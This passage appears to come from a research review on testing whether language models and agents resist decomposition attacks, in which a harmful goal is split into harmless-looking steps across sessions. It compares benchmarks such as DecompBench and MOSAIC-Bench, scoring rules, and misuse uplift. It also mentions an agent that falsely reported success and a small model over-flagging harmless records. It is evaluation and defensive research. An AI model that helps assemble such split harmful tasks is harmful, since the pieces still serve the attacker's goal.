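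### Reasons to expect some carry-over

Single-request results can still be relevant to split tasks. The same weights produce the answers to a whole task and to its parts, so a model that has learned to answer cautiously on a subject may also be cautious with related questions. Jones and colleagues provide some evidence from tests in which one model handled every stage of a split task, including an openly harmful request. On the insecure-code tasks, all three Claude 3 models scored 0% on direct requests. When the tasks were split, Opus and Sonnet stayed at 0%, while Haiku, the smallest, rose to 3%. This difference could not have been predicted from the identical direct results.

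On a second set of 130 tasks involving hacking scripts, the models did keep the same order as in the direct results. Haiku went from 3.8% to 10.8%, Opus went from 1.5% to 0.8%, and Sonnet stayed at 0%. Haiku was the easiest to misuse both times, but Opus and Sonnet were never more than two tasks apart. These tests make direct results more likely to carry over because the model still received an openly harmful request, which the pieces of a truly decomposed task don't include. When an attacker could give that part to another model, Opus's score of zero offered little protection.

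The steps of a split task can also reveal its harmful purpose by accident. Kothamasu and colleagues tested three models on an older benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, which takes harmful tasks written as single requests and spreads them over several turns. The models refused between 7% and 24% of these tasks, compared with 2% to 6% of those in the researchers' own newer benchmark, which was built from tasks designed to be split. The researchers suggest that the individual steps in their benchmark are more harmless. If real attackers split tasks clumsily, ordinary refusal training will lead models to refuse more of them than a carefully built test would suggest.

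Splitting a task and reassembling the answers both take skill. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, an attacking model split 491 harmful programming tasks, and only 262 worked after reassembly. Glukhov and colleagues found that their attacking model often wrote questions that lacked the context needed to answer them, and sometimes repeated the original question. A question about a single fact may have no useful parts to split into.

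This protection depends on the attacker's ability, which better models can supply. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) reports experiments in which more capable models were better at recovering a whole from scattered pieces. According to the paper, this does not make every larger model more harmful, and the experiments can't show how common such attacks are in real use.

### What has to be measured

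Even a perfect refusal rate for whole harmful tasks does not guarantee that a model will refuse to help when those tasks are split into steps. A model that refused every openly harmful request and answered every harmless one would have a perfect single-request result, but it would still help with any harmful task that someone could divide entirely into harmless requests.

The size of the gap has to be measured, because it depends on how many harmful tasks divide this way and how well attackers can divide them, and neither can be worked out from the formulas. The arguments suggest that the gap should be small for tasks in which some piece has to be harmful in itself, and large for tasks in which every piece has an everyday use. Testers should report results for the two kinds of task separately, since an average over both may not be accurate for either.

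## Building a test in which only the scope changes

A matched test should change only the scope, but splitting a task usually changes other things, such as its wording, its length and the number of steps the model may take. Each of these can raise or lower the success rate, so a tester has to control each one before attributing a difference in success rate to scope.

Two benchmarks from 2026, each a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, come close to changing only the scope. DecompBench is the set of 253 agent tasks that Kothamasu and colleagues built to be split. MOSAIC-Bench contains 199 chains of three engineering tickets, which are short written requests to change a piece of software. Each ticket looks routine, but the three changes together leave the software open to attack.

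### Goals that are harmful as a whole

The test should use goals that would cause harm however the attacker asked for help, and that models usually refuse when given the whole task. If models already comply with the whole task, splitting it has little room to raise their success rate. Kothamasu and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 99 tasks involving a malicious user, taken from an older benchmark called OpenAgentSafety. The model completed 58.6% of them when asked directly, so splitting them could have raised its success rate by at most about 41 percentage points.

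DecompBench has four criteria for a task:

- The whole task is harmful.
- It needs several steps that depend on one another.
- Each step is harmless by itself, and all of them together achieve the harmful goal.
- The task is too hard for a weak model without safeguards.

The last criterion excludes tasks that an attacker could simply give to an unguarded model. Kothamasu and colleagues checked this by giving the 250 tasks in the first version of the benchmark to a small Llama model stripped of its refusal training. The model did not refuse any of the tasks, but it also failed to complete any. Brown and colleagues similarly kept only questions that leading models consistently refused and weaker open models could not answer.

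Selecting goals that a model refused when asked directly biases the measured refusal rate if the tester counts those same refusals in it. Suppose a model refuses each of 1,000 goals with a probability of 80%. The tester asks once and keeps the 800 or so goals that the model refused. The model appears to refuse 100% of direct requests on that set, but it would refuse only about 80% if the tester asked again. The tester can avoid this bias by measuring direct refusals in a new run, or by selecting the goals with models that aren't in the test.

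The mix of goals also matters, because the largest categories affect an average most. Financial crime and tampering with audit records together made up 46% of the tasks in the first version of DecompBench. In the revised version, no category consistently had the highest or lowest success rate across agents, so a different mix would probably have given similar overall results.

### Pieces that are harmless on their own

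To build tasks that divide cleanly, Kothamasu and colleagues first listed 335 basic actions available in a simulated workplace, such as querying a database or posting a message. They then wrote 101 seed tasks by hand in eight categories of harm. Each seed is a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of steps in which arrows run from each step to the ones that need its output and never form a loop. For a staff newsletter, arrows would run from "collect photos" and "get the staff list" to "lay out the page", and from there to "send".

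A program filled in each graph with suitable actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 then rejected graphs that no real attacker would plausibly pursue, GPT-4o wrote up the rest as tasks, and the researchers checked the tasks by hand.

A graph makes it likely that a task can be split, but it doesn't supply the pieces. A neutral step such as adding rows to a table may become harmful once the task specifies which rows. GPT-4o therefore split each finished task in a separate stage, using only the task and a description of the environment, as an attacker would have to. It produced 1,522 pieces from the 253 tasks, three to nine per task.

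Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian, the three filter models, labeled about 97% of these pieces benign. On a sample of 150 pieces, each filter agreed with a human annotator 95% to 99% of the time. High agreement is easy to reach when almost all the pieces are benign. For example, if the annotator flagged 3% of the pieces, a filter that labeled every piece benign would agree 97% of the time.

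About 46 of the 1,522 pieces (3%) were flagged, and these could be in as many as 46 different tasks. A tester can leave those tasks out and check whether the gap changes.

MOSAIC-Bench required each ticket to make sense as an independent engineering request, and rejected chains whose tickets didn't correspond to plausible divisions of the work. For 21 of the chains, it also arranged for five outside programmers to read the tickets without being told what the chain was for. The standard was that no more than one of the five should find a chain's tickets suspicious.

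### The same model, tools and budget

An agent is a model plus the software that gives it tools, instructions and a limit on its work. The software can change the result even when the model stays the same. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) tests how well agents carry out certain stages of a cyberattack. It includes two models that each ran in two programs, with three attempts at each of 203 tasks. Two of the programs, Codex CLI and Claude Code, have safety rules that blocked some tasks on all three attempts, and the published rates exclude those tasks.

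| Model and agent software | Tasks completed | Rate without blocked tasks | Rate with blocked tasks as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Inspect ReAct | 86 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex CLI | 81 | 44.8% | 39.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Inspect ReAct | 82 | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 86 | 43.7% | 42.4% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex CLI appears to be the riskier program if blocked tasks are excluded and the safer one if they count as failures. In a matched test, the way blocked tasks are counted could create or hide a gap between the two scopes, because safety rules are more likely to block a whole harmful task than a harmless-looking piece of it. The tester should include every task in the denominator at both scopes and report blocked tasks separately.

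A fair test also sets one budget for the whole task and divides it among the pieces when the task is split. In the first version of DecompBench, a full run of one model took about 15 hours on whole tasks and 36 hours on decomposed ones. Part of the difference is probably because refusals end a run early, but six pieces also give an agent more opportunities to work than one request does.

Even with equal budgets, smaller pieces may be easier to complete. To estimate this effect, the tester can run harmless tasks of the same length and difficulty at both scopes. If splitting raises the completion rate for harmless tasks by ten points, about ten points of the increase for harmful tasks may be unrelated to safety. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) pairs each harmful conversation with a harmless one that uses the same tools, and these pairs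 could serve as such a control.

The attacker's skill is another condition to hold fixed. *Helpful to a Fault* compares single prompts with an automated attacker that adopts a persona and adapts its follow-ups to the agent's replies. The attacker got agents to complete substantially more illicit tasks, but the comparison changes the persona and strategy along with the number of turns, so it can't isolate the effect of scope.

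The person or model that splits the tasks can also affect the result. *Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced MT-AgentRisk, which spreads harmful agent tasks over a conversation. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder, split the same 100 tasks. Both versions raised the attack success rate for every agent tested, and Claude's raised it slightly more. Four human experts also split 25 tasks each. On these, the success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 39% for direct requests to 93%. On a different set of 100 tasks with automated splits, it rose from 44% to 88%.

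The two sets contain different tasks, so the larger increase for the experts is only weak evidence that they were better at splitting. Still, a tester who uses a poor splitter will measure a small gap even if the model is easy to misuse. A safety report should identify the splitter and give evidence of its skill, such as how often it succeeds against a model known to be vulnerable.

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* describes a well-controlled comparison of models at one scope. One model split each of 600 harmful goals into five questions and later combined the answers, and a fixed panel of four models judged the results. Only the model that answered the questions changed. To measure a cross-scope gap, a tester would also have to give each model the 600 goals directly and score the answers the same way.

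### The wording of the direct request

DecompBench's instructions to GPT-4o called for a direct command that names the harmful act and gives no backstory or motive. Real attackers have reason to be less candid. Talos found that a plain claim of permission was usually enough to get a model's help. The benchmark's refusal rates for whole tasks may be higher than the rates for direct requests that attackers would write. If so, part of the gap between whole and split tasks comes from how bluntly the direct requests are worded.

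The direct requests in MOSAIC-Bench are a closer match. Each one combines the work of all three tickets into a single ordinary-looking ticket that describes the code to write without calling it a vulnerability. The Claude agents still refused most of these requests, apparently because they recognized the effect of the change from its technical description. This makes it harder to explain the gap by blunt wording alone.

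The most exact control is to paste all the pieces, word for word, into one prompt. Suppose the success rate is 2% for a plain direct request, 20% for the pasted pieces and 50% for the same pieces in separate sessions. Of the 48-point gap, 18 points come from replacing the direct request with the pieces, and 30 come from separating them. The test should still include the plain direct request because it resembles the developer's published result.

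### What carries over from piece to piece

Kothamasu and colleagues clear the conversation after every piece but leave the files and databases as the agent left them. They reset the whole environment only between tasks. An agent working on the sixth piece can't read the first five requests, but it can open the files it produced in response to them. MOSAIC-Bench works similarly. Each ticket starts a new session, but the program keeps the earlier changes.

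This setup represents separate sessions on a shared system. The model can inspect the earlier work, so it has more information than a chatbot would have if someone asked six questions from six accounts. A report on a decomposed test should therefore specify whether conversations, files and account memory persisted between pieces, because "we cleared the history" could describe several different tests.

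In MT-AgentRisk the conversation continues throughout, so its results are for multi-turn attacks, even for tasks that it classifies as decomposed.

On 70 tasks, Li and colleagues found that the success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose as conversations got longer, even when the additional turns had nothing to do with the task. A comparison between one conversation and separate sessions should therefore use the same pieces in the same order at both scopes and add nothing to either.

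### Scoring the end state

A model's replies don't reliably show what an agent has done. In one DecompBench run, an agent completed the early pieces of the task, then misread a reply and passed the wrong value to the later ones. It reported success at every stage but had made none of the intended changes. A judge who read only the messages would probably have counted the attack as successful.

Kothamasu and colleagues avoid this by giving each task a set of checkpoints, which are yes-or-no conditions on the final state of the environment. A script checks the conditions it can, such as whether a particular row is in a database, and a language model judges the rest, such as whether a forged document is plausible. The attack succeeds only if every checkpoint passes. The researchers record refusals separately, whether or not the attack succeeds.

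The share of checkpoints passed is a useful second measure, but it needs a baseline. Claude Opus 5 passed 13.7% of checkpoints on whole tasks, although it refused 96% of those tasks and fully completed none. Some checkpoints may be easy to pass, or already met before the agent starts. Running the checks on an untouched environment would show how many are already met.

MOSAIC-Bench built such a baseline into its selection of chains. For each chain, it applied reference versions of the three changes in order and ran an automated attack after each one. A chain qualified only if the attack failed after the first and second changes and succeeded after the third. A successful attack therefore depends on the combination of changes.

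They also reran 100 of the attacks that had succeeded against the agents' code, and all 100 exposed a real weakness. With no false alarms in 100 cases, the 95% upper limit on the false alarm rate is about 3%, assuming the sample is representative. The sample came from the five most common types of weakness, so the limit may not apply to rarer ones.

This kind of scoring also captures safe behavior that a refusal count would miss. When OpenAI's Codex agents received the direct requests in MOSAIC-Bench, they mostly wrote a secure version of the feature instead of refusing, so a refusal count would make them look compliant.

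Counting partial refusals as safe can also lead a tester to underestimate the risk. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, GPT-5.2 fully refused only 1.8% of the harmless-looking questions but partly refused another 19.2%, the highest partial rate of the eight models. Its answers were still useful to the attacker when recombined.

Li and colleagues also scored completed tasks, using GPT-4.1 as a judge to read the record of each run and classify it as completed, rejected or failed. Keyword rules agreed with the judge in 95% of the cases examined, and human reviewers agreed with it in 94%. The check covered only runs the judge had marked as completed, so it is good evidence that few of the counted successes were false, but it can't show how many successes the judge missed.

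The same tasks can produce a very different attack success rate under another scoring rule. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* defines the rate as the share of harmful conversations whose final reply is not a refusal. An attack therefore counts as successful if the agent agrees to the last request but fails to carry it out, while an agent that does the damage earlier and refuses the last request counts as safe. These rates are not comparable with those of Li and colleagues, although both sets of experiments use MT-AgentRisk and report an "attack success rate".

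*AgentDoG2* (2026) sets a stricter rule for its decomposition tests. An attack succeeds only if the agent carries out a target action that the testers fixed in advance and the result persists. Preparatory steps don't count. This prevents testers from labeling an attack successful because the agent did something vaguely related to the goal, but it also excludes partial progress that a real attacker could finish by hand.

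### What the two benchmarks found

Kothamasu and colleagues tested seven agents. Six refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks but only 6% to 17% of the decomposed ones. Their full success rates were at most 2.8% on whole tasks and between 43% and 68% on decomposed tasks. The seventh, Qwen3-Coder, refused only about a quarter of the whole tasks, and its success rate doubled from 16% on whole tasks to 32% on decomposed ones.

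Differences of this size can't be due to the choice of tasks within the benchmark. Because every goal appears at both scopes, a tester can count b, the number of goals that the attacker reaches only when the task is split, and c, the number reached only when it is whole. For n goals,

gap = (b − c) / n

with a standard error of about √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n. The smallest gap among the six agents belongs to Claude Opus 5, with b = 108, c = 0 and n = 253. That is a gap of 42.7 points with a standard error of 3.1, or roughly 37 to 49 points at 95% confidence. The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent, but many of them grew from the same 101 seeds, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

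It also leaves out variation between runs. Three agents had three runs each, and the standard deviation of their decomposed success rates was between 1.8 and 3.8 points. The other four had a single run. That many runs is adequate for detecting a gap of 40 points, but would be a weak basis for ranking two agents a few points apart.

In MOSAIC-Bench, nine coding agents produced exploitable software in 53% to 86% of chains when they received the tickets one at a time. They refused only twice in all of these runs. When four of the agents received the direct requests, the rate of exploitable software was between 0% and 20.4%. Those four agents span the full range of results on separate tickets, so the comparison doesn't depend on having chosen unusually weak agents for one side. All of these rates describe the code before review.

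The two benchmarks differ in their tasks, their scoring and the wording of their direct requests, but in both, the refusal rate for whole tasks does not hold when the tasks are split into steps. A developer whose agent refuses nine in ten whole tasks of these kinds has no basis for expecting a similar rate when they are split.

### Tasks that were not made for splitting

MT-AgentRisk gives a much smaller average gap. Li and colleagues collected 365 harmful tasks for agents that use tools such as files, databases and web browsers. Most came from older benchmarks that present each task whole. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to turn each task into a conversation of about three turns. Across six models, the success rate rose by an average of 16 points, ranging from 8.8 to 27.1.

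Only 30% of the 365 conversations divide the task into parts. In the other 70%, the harmful request stays intact and the agent reaches it indirectly, so the average mostly reflects disguised requests. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, success rates were similar, at 69% for divided tasks and 73% for the others. But the two types contain different tasks, and similar rates don't show that the model fails for the same reason in both.

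Models also completed many of the borrowed tasks in their original form, as direct requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 44.7% of them. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest success rate in conversations, 88.6%, but the smallest increase, 8.8 points, because its rate for direct requests was already about 80%. A small gap between scopes can mean that a model is safe at both or unsafe at both, and readers can't tell which if a report gives only the gap.

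Kothamasu and colleagues ran three agents on both benchmarks, and the results show how much the choice of tasks matters. Splitting the tasks raised the success rate by 16 points for GPT-5-mini and 13 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 on MT-AgentRisk, and by about 68 points for both on DecompBench. Qwen3-Coder had the largest increase of the three on MT-AgentRisk, at 21 points, but the smallest on DecompBench, at 16 points.

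Two differences in the tasks help explain this. Agents refused more of the whole tasks in DecompBench than in MT-AgentRisk, which left more room for the success rate to rise when the tasks were split. They refused more of the split tasks in MT-AgentRisk, probably because its steps reveal more of the harmful purpose. A developer who borrows tasks that don't divide cleanly could therefore unintentionally report a misleadingly small gap.

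### Rates among tasks that can be split

Tasks built for splitting have the opposite bias. MOSAIC-Bench began with about 400 candidate chains and kept 199. It rejected about 45% of the others because their automated attack gave unstable results, 25% because they divided the work artificially, and 20% because they duplicated another chain. If none of the rejected chains could have worked, the range of 53% to 86% would correspond to about 26% to 43% of all candidates. The real figure is probably higher, since a duplicate of a working chain would usually work too.

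Even the 400 candidates came from a search for chains likely to succeed, so the rates don't measure what share of all harmful programming goals someone could reach through routine tickets. DecompBench has the same limit, because its criteria admit only tasks that can be split into harmless parts. Both benchmarks estimate how often an agent completes a harmful task when a suitable split exists. To estimate the risk from a wider range of goals, a tester would have to sample goals before knowing whether they can be split, try to split each one, and count the failures.

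The selection could also favor or penalize particular models. Some of the models that helped build the MOSAIC-Bench chains were later tested on them. Agents based on these models produced exploitable code in 60.1% of chains, compared with 69.9% for agents based on other models. The difference depends too much on which models happened to be in each group to prove much, but it doesn't suggest that the chains were especially effective against the models that helped write them.

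### Running the tests on newer models

The revised DecompBench results include GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but not Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The MOSAIC-Bench results cover even older models. Newer models may recognize more of the pieces, but they may also be better at completing the ones they accept, so it's hard to predict whether their results would be better or worse.

DecompBench was developed at Carnegie Mellon University. *A Browser Extension for Users, a Stress Test for Developers* (Williams, 2026), an article from the university, presents the benchmark as a way for developers to find out how attacks can be broken down. The article overstates the benchmark's effect when it claims that DecompBench "prevents malicious actors" from getting a chatbot to perform dangerous tasks. A benchmark can only measure the problem, and it protects no one until a developer runs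 it on a current model and acts on the result.

Running it should take only about two days of computing time per model, based on the timings for the first version. The larger difficulty is that both benchmarks are public. A developer may have trained a new model on the tasks, deliberately or by collecting them from the web, and the model could then refuse familiar pieces without getting better at handling new ones. A new run should therefore include fresh tasks, built by the same method and kept private until the test is over.

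## Telling refusal from inability, and added help from help available anyway

A low attack success rate may mean only that the model can't do the task, not that it refuses to, and a high rate may overstate the model's contribution if the attacker could have succeeded without it. Both misreadings are more likely when a task is split into steps, because models seldom refuse the individual steps and attackers can often get help with them elsewhere.

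### Why decomposed tasks fail

Kothamasu and colleagues sorted the DecompBench results into tasks the agent completed, tasks in which it refused at least one piece, and tasks it attempted but did not finish. No task was both completed and refused, so the shares of the three groups add up to 100%.

| Agent, on decomposed tasks | Completed | Refused | Attempted but not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
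| GPT-5-mini | 68.3% | 5.7% | 26.1% |
| GPT-5 | 64.4% | 9.1% | 26.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.2% | 16.6% | 35.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.1% | 6.2% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.7% | 14.6% | 42.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 53.0% | 5.5% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 32.0% | 1.8% | 66.1% |

When agents failed on decomposed tasks, they had usually tried the task rather than refused it. Failed attempts made up between 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 97% (Qwen3-Coder) of these failures. On whole tasks, refusals made up at least 88% of the failures for every agent except Qwen3-Coder. A developer could truthfully report that attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 52% of decomposed tasks, but the model refused in only about a third of those cases.

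GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Refusals, which better safety training could explain, account for about 11 of the 20 points between the two OpenAI models but only 8 of the 25 points between the two Claude models. After reading records of the runs, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed the larger models' failures to overthinking. They don't report how many failures it caused, and each of the larger models had only one run. If they are right, a different reasoning setting might raise a model's success rate without changing its safety training.

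The listed causes of failure are mostly ordinary mistakes. Misuse of a service or its commands was the most common cause for four of the seven agents, though no single cause explained more than 30% of any agent's failed attempts. In one run, the agent identified the table it had to change but kept sending badly formed commands until it ran out of steps. GPT-5-mini had 198 failed attempts over three runs, and in 57% of them the first error came in the last third of the pieces. An attacker who was watching could correct some of these late errors by hand, so the failures offer less protection than the success rate suggests.

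Some failed attempts may still reflect caution. The category includes every unfinished task without an explicit refusal, and two of the listed causes are unconvincing content and wording that reveals the harmful purpose. A model reluctant to deceive anyone could produce either without explicitly refusing. The Codex agents in MOSAIC-Bench did something similar when they wrote a secure feature instead of the vulnerable one requested. The figures of 68% to 97% are therefore upper limits on the share of failures caused by inability.

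### When a weak model looks safe

An attack success rate can mislead because it doesn't distinguish refusal from inability. Neither GPT-5-mini nor the unguarded Llama model from DecompBench's difficulty check completed any whole tasks, so both have a success rate of zero. GPT-5-mini has strong safeguards on these tasks and refused 88% of them. The Llama model has no safeguards and refused none, but it passed only 5.9% of the checkpoints.

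Published safety scores can also fail to separate refusal from inability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined several agent benchmarks, including AgentHarm, a set of harmful multi-step tasks. They calculated a model's safety as one minus its average score for carrying out the tasks, leaving out refusals, which AgentHarm records separately. Of 18 models released in 2024 and 2025, Llama-3.1-8B was the safest by this measure, at 0.89, compared with 0.60 for GPT-4.1. This score alone doesn't distinguish between the small model refusing the tasks and failing at them. The model may also have been too suspicious, since it labeled 96% of harmless records unsafe on another benchmark.

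If a model is safe only because it lacks the skill to complete a harmful task, that safety will probably shrink as models improve. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), which tests coding agents whose actions have physical effects, provides unusually clear evidence because no model refused a task at any setting. GPT-6 Astra reached an unsafe outcome in 72% of runs at low reasoning effort, 75% at medium and 94% at high. Customers can raise the reasoning effort in the settings, so this kind of safety can shrink even without a new model.

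Tests of prompt injection support the same conclusion. In *CapLite* (2026), no attacks succeeded against four small models under one defense, but those models also completed fewer than 10% of their tasks. Under another defense, the attack success rate rose with model size, from 3.0% to 14.2% in the Qwen3 family. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) reports that less capable models sometimes "failed safely" because they couldn't follow the multi-step instructions the attack required. These rates don't apply to decomposed tasks, but both kinds of attack need a model competent enough to carry them out.

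In the DecompBench results, newer models don't always complete more tasks than older ones, but a developer still shouldn't count failed attempts as protection. If a successor to GPT-5.6 Sol refused the same 16.6% of decomposed tasks and made no mistakes on the rest, its attack success rate would rise from 48% to 83%.

### Pairing each task with a harmless twin

A tester can separate caution from inability by checking whether the model can do equivalent harmless work. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 212 risky tasks for coding agents with a "capability twin", which keeps the same workflow but removes the danger. A risky task counts toward the safety score only if the agent completes its twin. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, completed 92.0% of the twins and caused verified harm on 20.9% of the tasks that counted. Inability is a poor explanation for most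 of the remaining 79%, because the agent had already done the equivalent harmless work.

Suppose two agents each complete 30% of a set of harmful tasks that have been split into steps. The weaker agent completes 40% of the tasks' harmless twins, and the stronger one completes 95%. If each agent also completed the harmless twin of every harmful task it completed, the weaker agent did harm in 75% of the cases where it was able to, and the stronger one in about 32%. Their attack success rates are identical, but the weaker agent would probably become much more dangerous with better skills.

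For a decomposed task, the harmless control described earlier can serve as the twin if it is run both whole and split. Comparing the two runs also shows whether splitting makes the task harder. Brown and colleagues found that models answered WMDP questions less accurately when the questions were split than when they were asked directly. WMDP is an older set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, which models usually answer without refusing. A success rate on decomposed tasks can therefore combine a gain from avoiding refusals with a loss from dividing the work, and the twins help to measure the loss.

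### Misuse uplift

A high success rate has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't reveal what the attacker could have done without the model. Brown and colleagues define misuse uplift on a set of tasks T as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

where r_attack is the share of tasks an attacker completes with the help of a guarded strong model, and r_weak is the share that an unguarded weak model completes when asked directly. If the attacker completes 60% of the tasks with the strong model and the weak model completes 55% alone, the uplift is five points, however alarming the 60% may look.

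Most older test sets are poorly suited to measuring uplift. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the WMDP questions without refusing, so an attacker had almost no refusals to get around. Brown and colleagues also used a simple jailbreak to test models on the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench, a set of openly harmful requests. Most models, including relatively weak ones, scored above 80%, so a stronger model could add little.

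To build their own set, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 generate 4,800 candidate biology questions by rewriting items from WMDP. Three filters then reduced the number:

- DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1, which rarely refuse such questions, had to agree on the answer. This left 4,042.
- A guarded model had to refuse the question, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet serving as the test. This left 1,227.
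- Two weaker models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, had to get the question wrong in at least four of five runs. This left 50.

The answer key treats agreement among three models as correct, so it would include any error that all three share. The refusal filter lowers the direct scores of the two Claude models by construction, which is the selection bias described earlier. That filter did not use GPT-5, so GPT-5's low direct score is easier to interpret. The difficulty filter lowers the weak models' scores in the same way, so a fair baseline requires new runs.

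There is some evidence that the questions test real knowledge. Across ten models with low refusal rates, scores on the new set had a rank correlation of 0.94 with general ability in biology, compared with 0.11 for WMDP. The same method produced 15 cybersecurity questions, on which the uplift was smaller, partly because models refused fewer of them in the first place.

### Working out the uplift for GPT-5

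With GPT-5 as the strong model, the cross-scope gap on the biology questions is 44 points (from 1.3% to 45.3%), but the attacker's gain is much smaller. On a question with four options, guessing is right 25% of the time, and the weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored close to that. Using 25% as the baseline gives

Δ ≈ 45.3% − 25% = 20.3 points

The other 24 points or so arise because the direct test gives a refusal less credit than a random guess.

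Guessing also affects the 45.3%. If the attacker learns the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, then

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.453

which gives k ≈ 0.27. On this simple model, splitting the questions gave the attacker real answers to about 27% of them. Fifty questions is a small sample, too. As an estimate for all questions of this type, the 45.3% could have a 95% margin of error of up to 14 points in either direction, so the uplift is probably above zero but could be well under ten points.

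### Keeping the tools and removing the strong model

The uplift formula compares an attacker who uses a task-splitting method against a weak model that simply answers the question. Part of the difference may come from the method rather than the strong model, so the tester should add a run without the strong model that keeps the same splitter, software, number of attempts and way of combining answers.

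Brown and colleagues ran a version of this control in which Qwen2.5-7B split the questions, answered the pieces and combined the answers. It scored between 27.6% and 33.2%, depending on the number of pieces, but the score did not rise steadily with more pieces. If the questions were the same, GPT-5's answers still account for most of the gain, between 12 and 18 of about 20 points.

The balance was different in *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, where a weak model's mean score on harmful biology tasks rose from 62.3 out of 100 alone to 75.3 with tools and 83.1 with tools and a strong model's help. Without the tools-only score, a reader would credit the strong model with nearly 21 points instead of about 8. Even the 8-point estimate is rough, because there were only eight scenarios and scores varied widely between them.

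### Is the help available anyway?

Critics of these tests can fairly object that a guarded model adds little risk by answering the pieces of a decomposed task, since the pieces are harmless questions that an attacker could take to a search engine or an open model (one whose weights anyone can download). Brown and colleagues accept much of this objection for older benchmarks. They found that internet searches and unguarded open models were enough to solve most of the tasks in those benchmarks.

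Their own results with stronger open models also support the objection. Qwen3-235B scored 73% on the biology questions by itself and 73% with GPT-5's help, an uplift of zero. The 73% may be slightly too high, since a Qwen3 model helped to set the answer key. Gemini 2.5 did raise Qwen3-235B's score by 12 points, so at least one guarded model could still help a strong open model. With Llama-3.1-405B as the attacker's model, GPT-5 added 37 points, but Llama had scored only 34% alone, partly because it refused questions. Removing its refusal training would probably have raised the baseline and reduced the uplift. Any uplift figure is therefore specific to the weak model used to measure it, and it will go out of date as better open models appear.

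DecompBench has a similar problem. Kothamasu and colleagues tested their small unguarded model only on the whole tasks, not on the pieces. GLM-5.3, a much larger open model, completed 53% of the decomposed tasks, more than GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. An attacker able to run GLM-5.3 would have had no obvious reason to use the other two for these tasks. The benchmark's success rates therefore don't measure added risk.

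Brown and colleagues reply that a guarded model can help even an attacker who has a good open one. A developer's service may run a hundred times faster than the attacker's own computer, or come with tools and private data. Speed matters less if the attacker can rent hardware. Access to tools and data seems a stronger reason, especially for agents. For example, a company's approved agent may be the only one connected to the database that an employee wants to tamper with, and downloading another model would not connect it to the database.

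They also suggest that a weak model can stand in for a person without expertise, who may not know what to ask a search engine or how to judge the results. This is plausible, but a small language model is an imperfect substitute for a human beginner, and the uplift formula leaves out searching. To answer the objection, a tester should give the weak model a search tool in the baseline run and use the best open model that the attacker could realistically operate.

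The objection that help is available elsewhere also applies to direct requests. If an open model can already complete a harmful task, a guarded model prevents little harm by refusing the whole task. A developer who uses this objection to dismiss a poor result on decomposed tasks should therefore also subtract what people could do without the model before presenting its refusal rate on direct requests as protection.

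## Checking whether single-request results predict decomposed results within a model family

Three sets of experiments tested several models from the same developer on the same harmful tasks, both whole and split into steps. DecompBench (Kothamasu and colleagues) covers three OpenAI models and two Anthropic models. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) covers two from each company. Brown and colleagues' biosecurity questions cover four OpenAI models and two old versions of Claude. In all three, a model's score on whole tasks is a poor guide to its score on split tasks, but the models mostly rank in the same order on both.

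### Results by family

| Test and measure | Family | Model | Whole task | Split task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecompBench, tasks refused | OpenAI | GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% |
| | | GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% |
| | | GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% |
| | Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% |
| | | Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% |
| MOSAIC-Bench, exploitable code produced | OpenAI | GPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 85.9% |
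| | | GPT-5.4 | 9.3% | 61.8% |
| | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 58.8% |
| | | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.9% | 53.3% |
| Biosecurity questions, correct answers obtained (older models) | OpenAI | GPT-4o | 42.0% | 68.4% |
| | | o3-mini | 77.7% | 82.0% |
| | | o3 | 31.3% | 52.0% |
| | | GPT-5 | 1.3% | 45.3% |
| | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 41.6% |
| | | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 52.8% |

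DecompBench measures refusals, so higher figures are safer, while the other two tests count successful attacks, so lower figures are safer. The figures for GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are averages over three runs.

### The level does not carry over

GPT-5.6 Sol refused 237 of the 253 whole tasks in DecompBench and completed none of them. When the tasks were split, it completed 122. Kothamasu and colleagues don't publish the overlap between the two groups, but the totals set a minimum. Sol failed to refuse only 16 whole tasks. Even if it completed all 16 of those when they were split, the rest of the 122 must be tasks that it had refused:

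122 − (253 − 237) = 106

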